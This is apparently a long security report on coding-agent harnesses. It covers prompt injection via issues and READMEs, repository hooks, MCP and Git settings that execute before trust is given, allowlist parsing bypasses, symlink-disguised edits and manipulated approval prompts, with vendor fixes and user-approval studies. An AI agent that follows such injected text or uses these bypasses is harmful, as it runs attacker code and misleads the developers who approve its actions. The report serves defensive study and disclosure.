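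The injected text could come from a GitHub issue. If a project's maintainer clicked the button to work on the issue with an agent, Copilot opened a cloud workspace and automatically processed the issue's description. The attack didn't work with Claude models, which had no access to the vulnerable tool, so it mainly threatened users on GitHub's free tier. ahacker1 found the flaw by asking an AI security tool, Hacktron, to look for a way around Microsoft's earlier fixes.

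Careful programming can close gaps like these one at a time, but deciding which files should require approval is harder. A rule that covers only dotfiles could miss the file in Cursor's workspace-file bypass, because its name needn't start with a dot. Snowflake's *Permission modes* gives a broader list, which includes workspace files and several kinds of build file. One entry is package.json, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and scripts. Developers ask agents to change that file all the time. If the harness requires approval for every change, users will probably start to approve without reading, but if it never does, an attacker can change a script that the developer runs every day.

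The check also covers only some of the ways an agent can write a file. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that the rules don't protect against every write by terminal commands or other tools. Users who allow all actions, or who have saved an approval for that file, won't see the prompt. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that the built-in file tools work outside the sandbox, so the sandbox won't stop their writes when the prompt doesn't appear. A file that a command writes inside the sandbox may also run outside it later.

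### Keeping permissions out of the project

Vendors can avoid part of the problem by storing permissions where project files can't override them. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, when a Copilot user chooses to always allow a terminal command or a website, VS Code saves the choice in the user's personal settings, and it doesn't copy approvals from the project's settings. A repository therefore can't supply its own approvals through its settings, and an agent that edits only project files can't add them.

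This protection works only if the agent cannot change the user's personal settings. In GitHub's 2025 demonstration, the settings file was the user's own and sat outside the project. VS Code now restricts edits to such files, but a terminal command run without a sandbox may still change them.

Some settings, such as build tasks and MCP servers, also have to stay in the project because teams share them. In August 2025, GitHub listed among its security improvements a dialog that users must accept before an MCP server starts. But according to Microsoft's current guide, servers configured in a project can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the project. If injected text adds a server to a trusted project, the confirmation for sensitive edits may be the only prompt the user sees before the attacker's program runs.

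## Repository files that run commands before the model acts

An attacker who supplies a whole project can include malicious agent settings in it, without having to trick an agent into editing them. Coding agents read some of these settings at start-up, before the developer has typed a request, so opening the folder can be enough to run the attacker's code.

Most of these attacks use one of three features:

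- A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. Teams use hooks to tidy code after each edit or to block changes to sensitive files.
- Local MCP servers start from commands in the project's MCP configuration.
- Git, the version-control program that most projects use, has settings that name other programs to run. Agents call Git in the background to find out which branch they are on and which files have changed.

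Security firms often report these flaws together with prompt injection, but they are harness flaws, which a better model would not fix.

### Claude Code's start-up settings

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025. They work for Check Point, which sells security products. All three flaws involved settings that Claude Code reads from the project so that a team can share them. Anyone who can add files to the project can change those settings.

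The researchers first added a hook that opened a calculator at start-up. After they accepted Claude Code's trust prompt, the calculator opened without a second request for approval. They had expected one because, according to the prompt, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and it did ask before running ordinary commands. In an advisory that appears in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, Anthropic acknowledged that the prompt had not properly explained that files could be executed without further approval. It fixed this in August 2025 by making the warning clearer.

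According to the new warning, a project's MCP servers could run commands, so the researchers looked for a way to start one without the user's consent. They found two project settings that approve MCP servers in advance. When a project contained these settings, its server started as soon as Claude Code did, and the calculator opened while the trust prompt was still unanswered. Anthropic fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2025-59536, by making the servers wait for the user's approval even if the project's settings had approved them.

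The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious project steal the user's API key, the credential that Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer, without running a command. The project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests for the model, directing them to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. Claude Code now waits for the user to accept the prompt before it makes any requests.

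The stolen key could also expose a team's files, because Anthropic's API lets a team share a storage area, and any key belonging to that area can reach files that colleagues have uploaded. Anthropic blocks downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy and downloading that.

### An approved server that could change

Aim Labs found in July 2025 that Cursor would start an MCP server without approval if the agent had just added it. If a project came with a server already configured, Cursor asked for approval, but only once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor recorded the approved server's name but not the command that started it.

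An attacker could add a harmless server to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor ran the new command when the colleague next synchronised the project and every time they opened it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the attacker needed permission to change a branch the victim was using, or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. The attacker is therefore more likely to be a malicious colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, than a stranger. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2.

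Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to the configuration, even an added space. The release notes didn't mention the vulnerability, so users had no particular reason to update quickly.

Codex has a similar safeguard for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex has recorded a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition since version 0.129.0, and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt. But the fingerprint doesn't cover any script that the hook runs, so an attacker could change the script without changing the approved definition.

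### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold published eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that Git has a performance setting, core.fsmonitor, whose value is a command that reports which files have changed. Git reads this setting from the project's .git folder and runs the command during routine operations, such as checking the project's status.

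The agents performed those operations in the background without turning the setting off, so a command that an attacker had put there ran with the developer's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Four of the eight flaws were still unpatched when Manifold published its findings. Cursor had fixed its flaw, and the table lists the other seven.

| Agent | When the attacker's command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
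|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, ultrareview | During the ultrareview command | Unpatched |
| Codex | While it collected information about the repository | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool |
| goose | During its review command, before it contacted a model | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | On the user's first keystroke | Unpatched |
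| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Unpatched |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Unpatched |

The attack works only if the repository arrives with its .git folder intact. An ordinary clone creates a new .git folder without the original's local settings, so a developer who only cloned projects from GitHub was safe from it. Archives, shared drives, synchronised folders and USB sticks preserve the folder. The attack's reach is therefore narrower than the list of affected agents might suggest, though programmers do send each other projects as archives.

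OpenAI published three CVE records for Codex on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. CVE-2026-19592 covers the same setting as GitSpawn, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) lists a score of 7.3. The other two concern the Codex desktop app and different Git settings. In CVE-2026-19593, the project's settings made Git run a filter, a program that processes files as Git reads or writes them. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* describes a flaw that let a project choose the folder from which Git loads its own hooks.

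OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 for the filter flaw. That looks too high, because the victim still has to open a folder the attacker has prepared, and the attacker gains much the same access as with the flaw scored 7.3.

Running Git commands in a project before the user has trusted it was already a well-known mistake. VS Code fixed it in 2021, under CVE-2021-43891, and JetBrains editors had the same problem. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Nizry found it in Claude Code while working for Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools. In November 2025, Anthropic released version 2.0.34, which stopped checking the project's Git status before the user had accepted the trust prompt. But Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the user accepted. One of them could start an attacker's program if the project's Git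 settings turned on signature verification and named that program as the verifier.

Nizry also found that hooks and one other Claude Code setting could run commands before the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic had fixed all these flaws by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Cloning a malicious repository and running Claude Code in it was enough to exploit the flaws in Claude Code's own settings, which a clone copies, but not those that relied on the .git folder. The article's warning about cloning does not make this distinction.

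Manifold found that Claude Code was again running the project's core.fsmonitor command at start-up in version 2.1.193, which Anthropic released on 25 June 2026. An automated test that opened a malicious folder and checked that nothing ran would probably have caught this before release. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), vendors marked five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, which means they had already heard about those flaws from someone else.

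A protection that Git introduced in 2022 doesn't stop GitSpawn, according to tests by grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents. Claude Code now stops it by blanking core.fsmonitor each time the agent calls Git, but Nizry and OpenAI both documented attacks through other Git settings. A more reliable fix is to avoid running Git in a folder until the user has accepted the trust prompt.

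### A nested repository, a fake git.exe and a swapped plugin

Some related attacks still work after an ordinary clone. In CVE-2026-26268, the attacker hid a second Git repository inside a normal-looking Cursor project. Git treats the hidden repository's contents as ordinary files, so cloning the project also copies its hooks. According to Doolpa (2026), a request as simple as fixing a failing test could lead the agent to run a Git command in the hidden repository, which would trigger the attacker's hook. The model acted first in this case, but it chose only a routine Git command.

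Doolpa reports scores of 9.9 and 8.1 for the flaw. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5 and published an advisory in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes the advisory as covering a sandbox escape.

On Windows, Cursor would also run any program named git.exe in the project's main folder. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. Cursor launched it when the project opened and kept launching new copies while the project stayed open. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and published it seven months later, after most of its requests for an update went unanswered.

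Cursor responded the next day that the report was outside its bug bounty programme because customers are responsible for choosing which repositories they open. It admitted failing to keep the researchers informed. The argument about responsibility is weak, since someone who opens a project to read its code has no reason to expect Cursor to mistake one of the project's files for Git. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told The Hacker News that VS Code doesn't do this and that Cursor introduced the behaviour itself.

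It is less clear how long the flaw lasted. Mindgard last tested for it on 30 April 2026, in version 3.2.16, the same version that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) lists. According to Cyber Security News, Cursor later told reporters that it had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. But Cursor's public response on 15 July named no fixed version, and the company issued no formal advisory.

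Cursor recommended its Workspace Trust feature, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. That helps only if Cursor looks for Git after the user has answered the trust prompt, and Mindgard didn't test whether it does. Another security firm, Cymulate, had reported in June that GitHub's Copilot CLI ran a project's git.exe before showing its trust prompt. Cymulate found the same type of flaw in Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app, and none of these vendors had released a fix by 4 June.

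Plugins had a similar problem. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, an identifier for one exact snapshot of its code, so that users keep getting the version that someone reviewed. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Git allows a branch to have a name that looks like a commit hash, and it may choose the branch over the commit when both match. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a different flaw that allowed the same substitution.

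The fix is to compare the installed code with the pin and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace, calls the attack "zero-click" because the malicious version installs without any action by the user. But the user must already have the plugin, and the attacker must control its repository. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier report on 925 skills that attackers could hijack by taking over their repositories.

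### What the trust prompt is worth

A trust prompt is useful only if the project can't do anything until the user accepts it. Claude Code failed to ensure this in both CVEs that Check Point reported, in Sonar's findings and in GitSpawn. It failed twice more in 2026. Before version 2.1.53, a project could skip the prompt by including a setting that turns off permission checks. In versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a project could pass for a folder that the user had already trusted, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068*. The attacker had to know or guess the location of such a folder.

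Even when an agent asks for trust before running commands, the user may not know what they are agreeing to. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) tested four command-line agents in which a project could start its own MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder. All four selected "yes" by default, so the user only had to press Enter to accept. Adversa, which sells AI security testing, found that the trust prompts differed in how much they revealed.

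| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code's prompt used to warn that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about whether the user had created the project or trusted it. The change seems to have undone part of Anthropic's response to Check Point's first report.

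Anthropic rejected Adversa's report. It treats accepting the trust prompt as consent to the project's entire configuration, so it considers anything that runs afterwards to be working as intended. Adversa accepts that Anthropic can set that policy, but argues that users can't give informed consent if the prompt doesn't show what will run. It also points out that Claude Code shows a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default, when a project's settings would turn off permission checks. Settings that approved the project's own MCP servers triggered no such warning, although those servers could run any program without the model's involvement. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product.

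Adversa has the better argument. Anthropic's rule is consistent, but few people asked whether they trust a folder would expect programs from it to start immediately and be able to read files anywhere on the machine. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt, though some sessions skip it.

Clearer wording would help, but even an expert can't reliably judge an unfamiliar project before opening it. Datadog, which is developing a product to detect attacks on coding agents, looked for ways to run code in trusted projects without using hooks. In Codex, it used an MCP server, which started without the separate review that hooks require. In Claude Code, it changed a project setting that controls where the system looks for programs, so Claude Code ran the project's own version of Git. Many other settings can have similar effects, and a reviewer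 would have to check all of them because an attacker needs only one.

Datadog therefore advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. If they wouldn't run that script on their own machine, they should open the project in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

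## Lists of commands that run without asking

Even after a developer trusts a project, the agent normally asks before it runs a command. One task may involve dozens of commands, so harnesses keep an allowlist of those that need no approval. Some entries come with the product, and users add others, often by choosing "don't ask again" at an approval prompt. An attacker tries to get the agent to write a command that the harness wrongly matches to an entry on the list.

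### From a line of text to a decision

The harness passes each command line that the model writes to a shell, the program that interprets commands and starts other programs. Bash is a common shell on Linux, while Windows has PowerShell and the older cmd. Before handing a line to Bash, Claude Code takes roughly these steps, according to Anthropic:

1. It splits the line into separate commands wherever it finds a separator, such as a semicolon or a line break.
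2. It strips certain prefixes that don't change which program runs, such as one that sets a time limit.
3. It compares each command with the user's rules. Deny rules come first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules.
4. It refuses the line if any part matches a deny rule. It runs the line unasked if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to a built-in set of read-only commands. Otherwise it asks the user or, in automatic mode, a classifier model.

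*Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex also applies the strictest matching rule. Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line is simple. OpenAI says that if a line contains variables, wildcards or nested commands, Codex treats the whole line as a single call to Bash, so a rule that allows one harmless program inside it doesn't apply.

That caution is sensible, because the harness checks the text before the shell has finished changing it. The shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs nested commands. Here is a harmless example:

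`echo "Today is $(date)"`

The echo command prints text, so it is a natural choice for an allowlist. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, a checker that looks at the first word finds only echo. A checker that also splits the line at separators gets the same result, because the line has none. But Bash runs the date command inside the brackets first, inserts its output into the sentence and then prints it. An attacker would replace date with a harmful command, which these checkers would also miss.

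### Matching on the first word

When Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, its command checker was very basic. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that the checker identified a command by little more than its first word.

Tracebit hid its injected text inside a copy of the GNU General Public License in a project's README. A programmer would recognise the licence and stop reading, but the model received all of it. The agent, Gemini CLI, then asked to search the README with grep, a common search program. Tracebit expected many users to approve this and allow grep for the rest of the session. The agent's next line also began with grep, but added a second command that sent the user's environment variables (named values that programs inherit from the shell, often including access tokens) to a remote server. Gemini CLI displays the commands it runs, so Tracebit padded the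 line with spaces to push the second command out of view.

Google raised the report's priority on 23 July and released a fix, version 0.1.14, two days later. By then several other people had found the same parsing flaw. The fixed version shows the whole line and asks about each additional program.

Google told Tracebit that Gemini CLI's security model centres on sandboxing, and that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. But the tool ran without one by default, so many users had only the AI model's judgement and the allowlist to protect them.

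Tracebit found that Codex and Claude Code resisted the attack, partly because they parsed commands more carefully. Claude Code still had parsing flaws, including CVE-2025-54795, which let a line built around `echo` run an untrusted command without approval. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which credits Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) lists version 1.0.20 as the fix. Anthropic later forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, so few vulnerable copies should remain.

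Cursor's allowlist missed nested commands, as in the date example, until version 1.3. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54131* gives this flaw a score of 6.4. The flaw affected only users who had switched to an allowlist, because Cursor asked before every terminal command by default.

### Gemini CLI on Windows

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found two flaws in Gemini CLI on Windows, the second of which emerged after Google had fixed the first. Gemini CLI could already parse each PowerShell line into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the line's parts, and check every command in the tree against the allowlist. But a bug made the tool always launch cmd instead, and it checked only the beginning of cmd lines. An attacker could add any command after an allowed one, much as Tracebit had done.

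After the fix, the parser found both commands in such a line. But PowerShell can also call functions in .NET, Microsoft's software framework, and some of those functions can start a program or run further code. The syntax tree doesn't classify these calls as commands, so the checker never examined them. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman used such a call to open the calculator with a line in which the checker found only a command to list files.

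The first flaw was an ordinary bug, but the second came from a wrong assumption about what can start a program in PowerShell. A safer checker would require approval for any line containing anything it doesn't recognise.

Gemini CLI also had gaps in its handling of Bash. In *Exploiting a parsing flaw in Gemini CLI to execute any command*, xplo1t-sec showed that it split input at five kinds of separator but not at line breaks, which also end a command in Bash. According to Mint Security, Gemini CLI now uses an open-source parser that stops simple chains of commands from running automatically, but Mint found another way past its permissions.

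The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026) reports that until version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI did not apply its allowlist in the mode that approves every tool call. Google warned that after the fix, some automated jobs might fail silently until their owners updated the allowlists.

### Safe programs with unsafe options

A checker can correctly identify every program in a command line and still approve a dangerous command. Claude Code used to allow several read-only programs by default, but searched each command line for options that would let them do more than read. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways around that search. RyotaK works for GMO Flatt Security, which sells security testing.

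Some of the bypasses used features that Anthropic had overlooked. The manual viewer `man` can pass a page to another program, and Claude Code blocked some ways of specifying that program but missed one. `sort` could run a compression program of the attacker's choice. The text-processing tool `sed` has a built-in instruction that runs shell commands.

In other cases, Claude Code and the program parsed the same option differently. Git accepts shortened option names, so an attacker could get a blocked option through by leaving off a few letters. Claude Code also treated every option of xargs, a tool that starts other programs, as taking a value, although one doesn't. It therefore parsed the attacker's program as a value and approved the line because the next word was echo. The eighth bypass used Bash variables to assemble a nested command from pieces, so the line never contained the characters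 that Claude Code checked for.

Anthropic fixed all eight in version 1.0.93 by listing what it permits instead of what it forbids. They share the identifier CVE-2025-66032. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) gives severity scores of 8.7 and 9.8 under two versions of the scoring system.

Even a perfect list of options wouldn't help with programs that run a project's own code. Formal's *Allowlisting Bash Commands* gives the example of ESLint, which checks JavaScript for mistakes and can take its configuration from a JavaScript file that it executes when it starts. An agent that can edit this file and run ESLint without asking can therefore run any code. Test commands and build tools, which developers most want to allow, create the same problem.

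### Shell built-ins in Cursor

Pillar's researchers found that Cursor ran some commands without asking even when the allowlist was empty. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, Lisichkin (2026) explains that Cursor's servers checked whether each command was an executable program. Shell built-ins are part of the shell, so the servers marked several of them as safe.

Several of these built-ins change environment variables, which can affect how other programs behave. One variable sets which program Git uses to display its output. Injected text could make the agent change that variable without prompting the user, then ask permission to list the project's branches. A user who approved this routine Git command, or had already allowed Git, would start the attacker's program. Other attacks needed no second command, because a line beginning with a built-in could itself run code or write to a file that the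 shell loads at start-up.

The security firm Elttam published research on similar uses of environment variables in 2020. Lisichkin says these uses posed little practical threat then because the attacker already needed access to the victim's machine. A coding agent can set the variables for the attacker.

Lisichkin reported the flaw, CVE-2026-22708, on 11 August 2025 and dates the fix to January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval when its servers can't classify a command. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists version 2.3 as the first fixed release and gives a severity score of 7.2. According to that record, the flaw affected only users who had turned on automatic running with an allowlist. CISA's assessment on the day of publication, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), listed no exploitation.

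### GuardFall

On 30 June 2026, Adversa AI's *GuardFall* tested whether old shell tricks worked against eleven open-source agents. Adversa used five kinds:

- quotation marks that break up a forbidden word until the shell removes them
- a variable that the shell turns into a space
- a nested command that produces the forbidden program's name
- encoded text that the line decodes and passes to a shell
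- a less obvious program that does the same damage

Adversa reports that ten of the eleven agents were exploitable, but only five of those ten had a command filter. Three had no filter and relied on the user's approval. The other two ran commands in a container, a disposable, isolated environment, and Adversa's attacks on them worked only with the container turned off. The table gives the available figures for the filters.

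| Agent | How it checks a command | Test cases that got past the filter |
|---|---|---|
| opencode | Searches for forbidden patterns | 16 of 16 |
| Goose | Searches for forbidden patterns | 22 of 23 |
| Cline, optional filter with a denylist only | Splits the line into words first | 8 of 13 |
| Roo Code | Splits the line into words first | 4 of 18 |
| Cline, optional filter with an allowlist and a denylist | Splits the line into words first | 2 of 13 |
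| Continue | Also checks variables, nested commands and where output goes | 0 of 21 |

The agents faced different sets of cases, so small differences between their results mean little. The two Cline rows are a fairer comparison because they cover the same 13 cases. Adding an allowlist cut Cline's failures from eight to two.

An attack that bypasses the filter succeeds only if the model also writes the command and the harness is set to run commands automatically. In Adversa's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused a direct request to delete files but often wrote the same command when it appeared to be part of a build file or a tool's documentation.

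Continue achieves its result by asking for approval often, including for many ordinary commands, such as one that creates a folder named after the current month. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that drops most of those prompts, and 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run in that mode. Adversa's description of Continue's design as "sound" is too strong, because Adversa also acknowledges that the design doesn't cover some nested commands and destructive options.

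### Blocking, allowing or containing

A denylist interrupts the user least, because everything runs unless a rule forbids it. It can catch an agent's mistakes, such as an accidental deletion. It is weak against an attacker, who needs only one form of the command that the list doesn't cover. In Anthropic's example, a rule against `git push` misses the command when an extra option comes before the word "push". UT Austin teaches students that such patterns guard against accidents, not against a determined program.

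Denylists can also fail for reasons unrelated to wording. According to Runtime Guard's *Why Your AI Agent's Built-In Safety Needs an Independent Enforcement Layer*, Adversa found in April 2026 that Claude Code stopped applying deny rules to lines with more than 50 commands. The user still got an approval prompt, but it didn't indicate that a deny rule had been broken. Cursor once offered a denylist too, but Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor planned to deprecate it, and advised users to switch to an allowlist in the meantime.

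Allowing only exact commands is safer, because the agent asks before running a command written any other way. Claude Code supports this with rules that contain no wildcard. But exact rules require a long list and cause frequent prompts, so users tend to add wildcards, which let an attacker choose part of the command. Anthropic warns that a rule allowing every Git command also allows an option that makes Git run a program named in the command line. Even an exact rule fixes only the text of the command, so a rule allowing a project's test command doesn't restrict what the tests do.

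Lisichkin wants to abandon allowlists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. The great advantage is that a sandbox works without parsing the command. Adversa objects that isolation protects little when the agent works on the real project with real credentials inside the sandbox, and that people turn it off when it gets in the way. The first objection is a reason to keep credentials out of the sandbox rather than to rely on parsing.

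An allowlist can also weaken a sandbox. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman note that allowlisted commands usually run outside the sandbox, so a command that the list matches by mistake can escape it. For most users, the best arrangement is probably to sandbox every command that can run in a sandbox and keep a very short allowlist of exact commands for the rest.

### What vendors now promise

Vendors don't present these lists as firm protection. In October 2025, Cursor said it didn't consider its allowlist a security control. Its current documentation describes all its automatic modes, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule isn't a security boundary around a program, and tells users who need firm limits on file and network access to use its sandbox.

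Like Anthropic, Cursor now steers users towards review by a classifier model, which it made its recommended default on 29 May 2026. But allowlisted calls still run immediately, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, while other shell commands go to the sandbox where possible and to the classifier otherwise. A command that wrongly matches the allowlist can therefore skip both the sandbox and the classifier.

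Claude Code also applies most allow rules before it runs the classifier. To limit the risk, it suspends the broadest rules in automatic mode, including those that allow every shell command or any Python script, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. It keeps narrow rules, such as one for a project's test command, even though the agent may have just edited the tests.

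## Approval prompts and the people who answer them

When no rule allows or forbids an action, the harness normally asks the developer. Vendors present this as a basic protection. Anthropic says that Claude Code, in Manual mode, "stops and asks you before most actions" that edit files, run commands or reach the network. OpenAI says Codex has a policy for when it "must stop and ask you before acting". VS Code asks before Copilot edits sensitive files, though its documentation warns that the check can miss some edits. Cursor promises the least, describing its automatic modes as guardrails instead of a firm boundary.

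Even when the agent asks for approval, the prompt can stop an attack only if it describes the action accurately and the developer reads it. Researchers have found problems with both.

### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes an attack that worked in some form on six coding assistants. Wiz sells a product that detects it. The attack uses a symlink, a file system entry that points to another file or folder. Writing to a symlink normally changes the file it points to.

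1. The attacker publishes a project containing a symlink that looks like an ordinary settings file. It points to a sensitive file in the developer's home folder.
2. The project's README says that setting up the project involves adding a line to the settings file.
3. The developer downloads the project and asks the agent to set it up.
4. The agent edits the supposed settings file, and the change lands in the sensitive file.

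In Wiz's main demonstration, the sensitive file listed the keys that can be used to log in to the machine, and the new line was the attacker's key. The attacker could then log in without a password if the machine accepted remote logins, which many laptops don't. Wiz also changed a file that the shell runs whenever it starts, and this attack doesn't depend on remote logins.

| Product | What the developer saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
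|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt with the symlink's name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the symlink's name | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the symlink's name | Fixed in version 1.19.6 |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button, after the edit | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the edit | Acknowledged the report, but announced no fix |
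| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged the report, but announced no fix |

Only the first three products asked for approval and named the wrong file. The others changed the file before the developer could object, so a more accurate prompt would not have helped. Augment also followed a symlink to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed the credentials in its chat, again without asking.

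In Claude Code, the model's visible reasoning identified the file as a symlink to Claude's own settings, but the approval prompt showed only a request to edit project_settings.json. The developer therefore had less information than the model, although the harness could have looked up the symlink's target itself.

Anthropic replied within a day that the attack was outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. It gave Adversa a similar answer about MCP servers. Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information and notes that Amazon, Cursor and Google all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability. Wiz does not say that Anthropic is wrong, but the rejection is hard to defend, because trusting a folder does not mean trusting edits to files outside it, and the prompt gave the user no way to learn the edit's real target.

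On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a symlink warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the warning probably didn't cover Wiz's test. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onward find the symlink's real target and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file.

Wiz recommends that every harness do this before showing a prompt, warn about any target outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user agrees. These are ordinary programming changes that don't depend on the model's judgement.

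### Prompts that the attacker helps to write

The model often explains its next action to the developer, and an attacker can also manipulate that explanation. Checkmarx, which sells code-security tools, named this attack "lies in the loop" in September 2025. According to Security Boulevard's *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools* (2025), its researchers got Claude Code to run a command of their choice by having it present a plan that sounded safe and reasonable.

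In December 2025, Checkmarx published a second version that forged the content of the approval dialog. In its demonstration, the user approved what looked like a harmless request, and a calculator opened.

Reading an approval prompt carefully offers limited protection because an attacker may have shaped its wording. A harness can help by showing the exact action in a part of the screen that the model's text can't alter, but the developer still has to see and understand the whole action. Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, for example, hid half of a command by padding it with spaces.

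### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them.

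Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

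The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to move away from manual approval. The drop during sessions is still worrying, because the setting was equally artificial throughout.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

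About three-quarters of the respondents pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense as a precaution against an agent's mistakes but works less well against prompt injection, because an attacker who wants a developer's credentials must first get the agent to read something. Most respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but if an approval prompt named a symlink, they wouldn't know they were doing so.

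Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some types of action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often did this for at least one of seven types of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

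Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without scrutiny. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general.

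*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that reducing the number of prompts would solve the problem. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent as it took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately approved about 40% of these unwanted actions.

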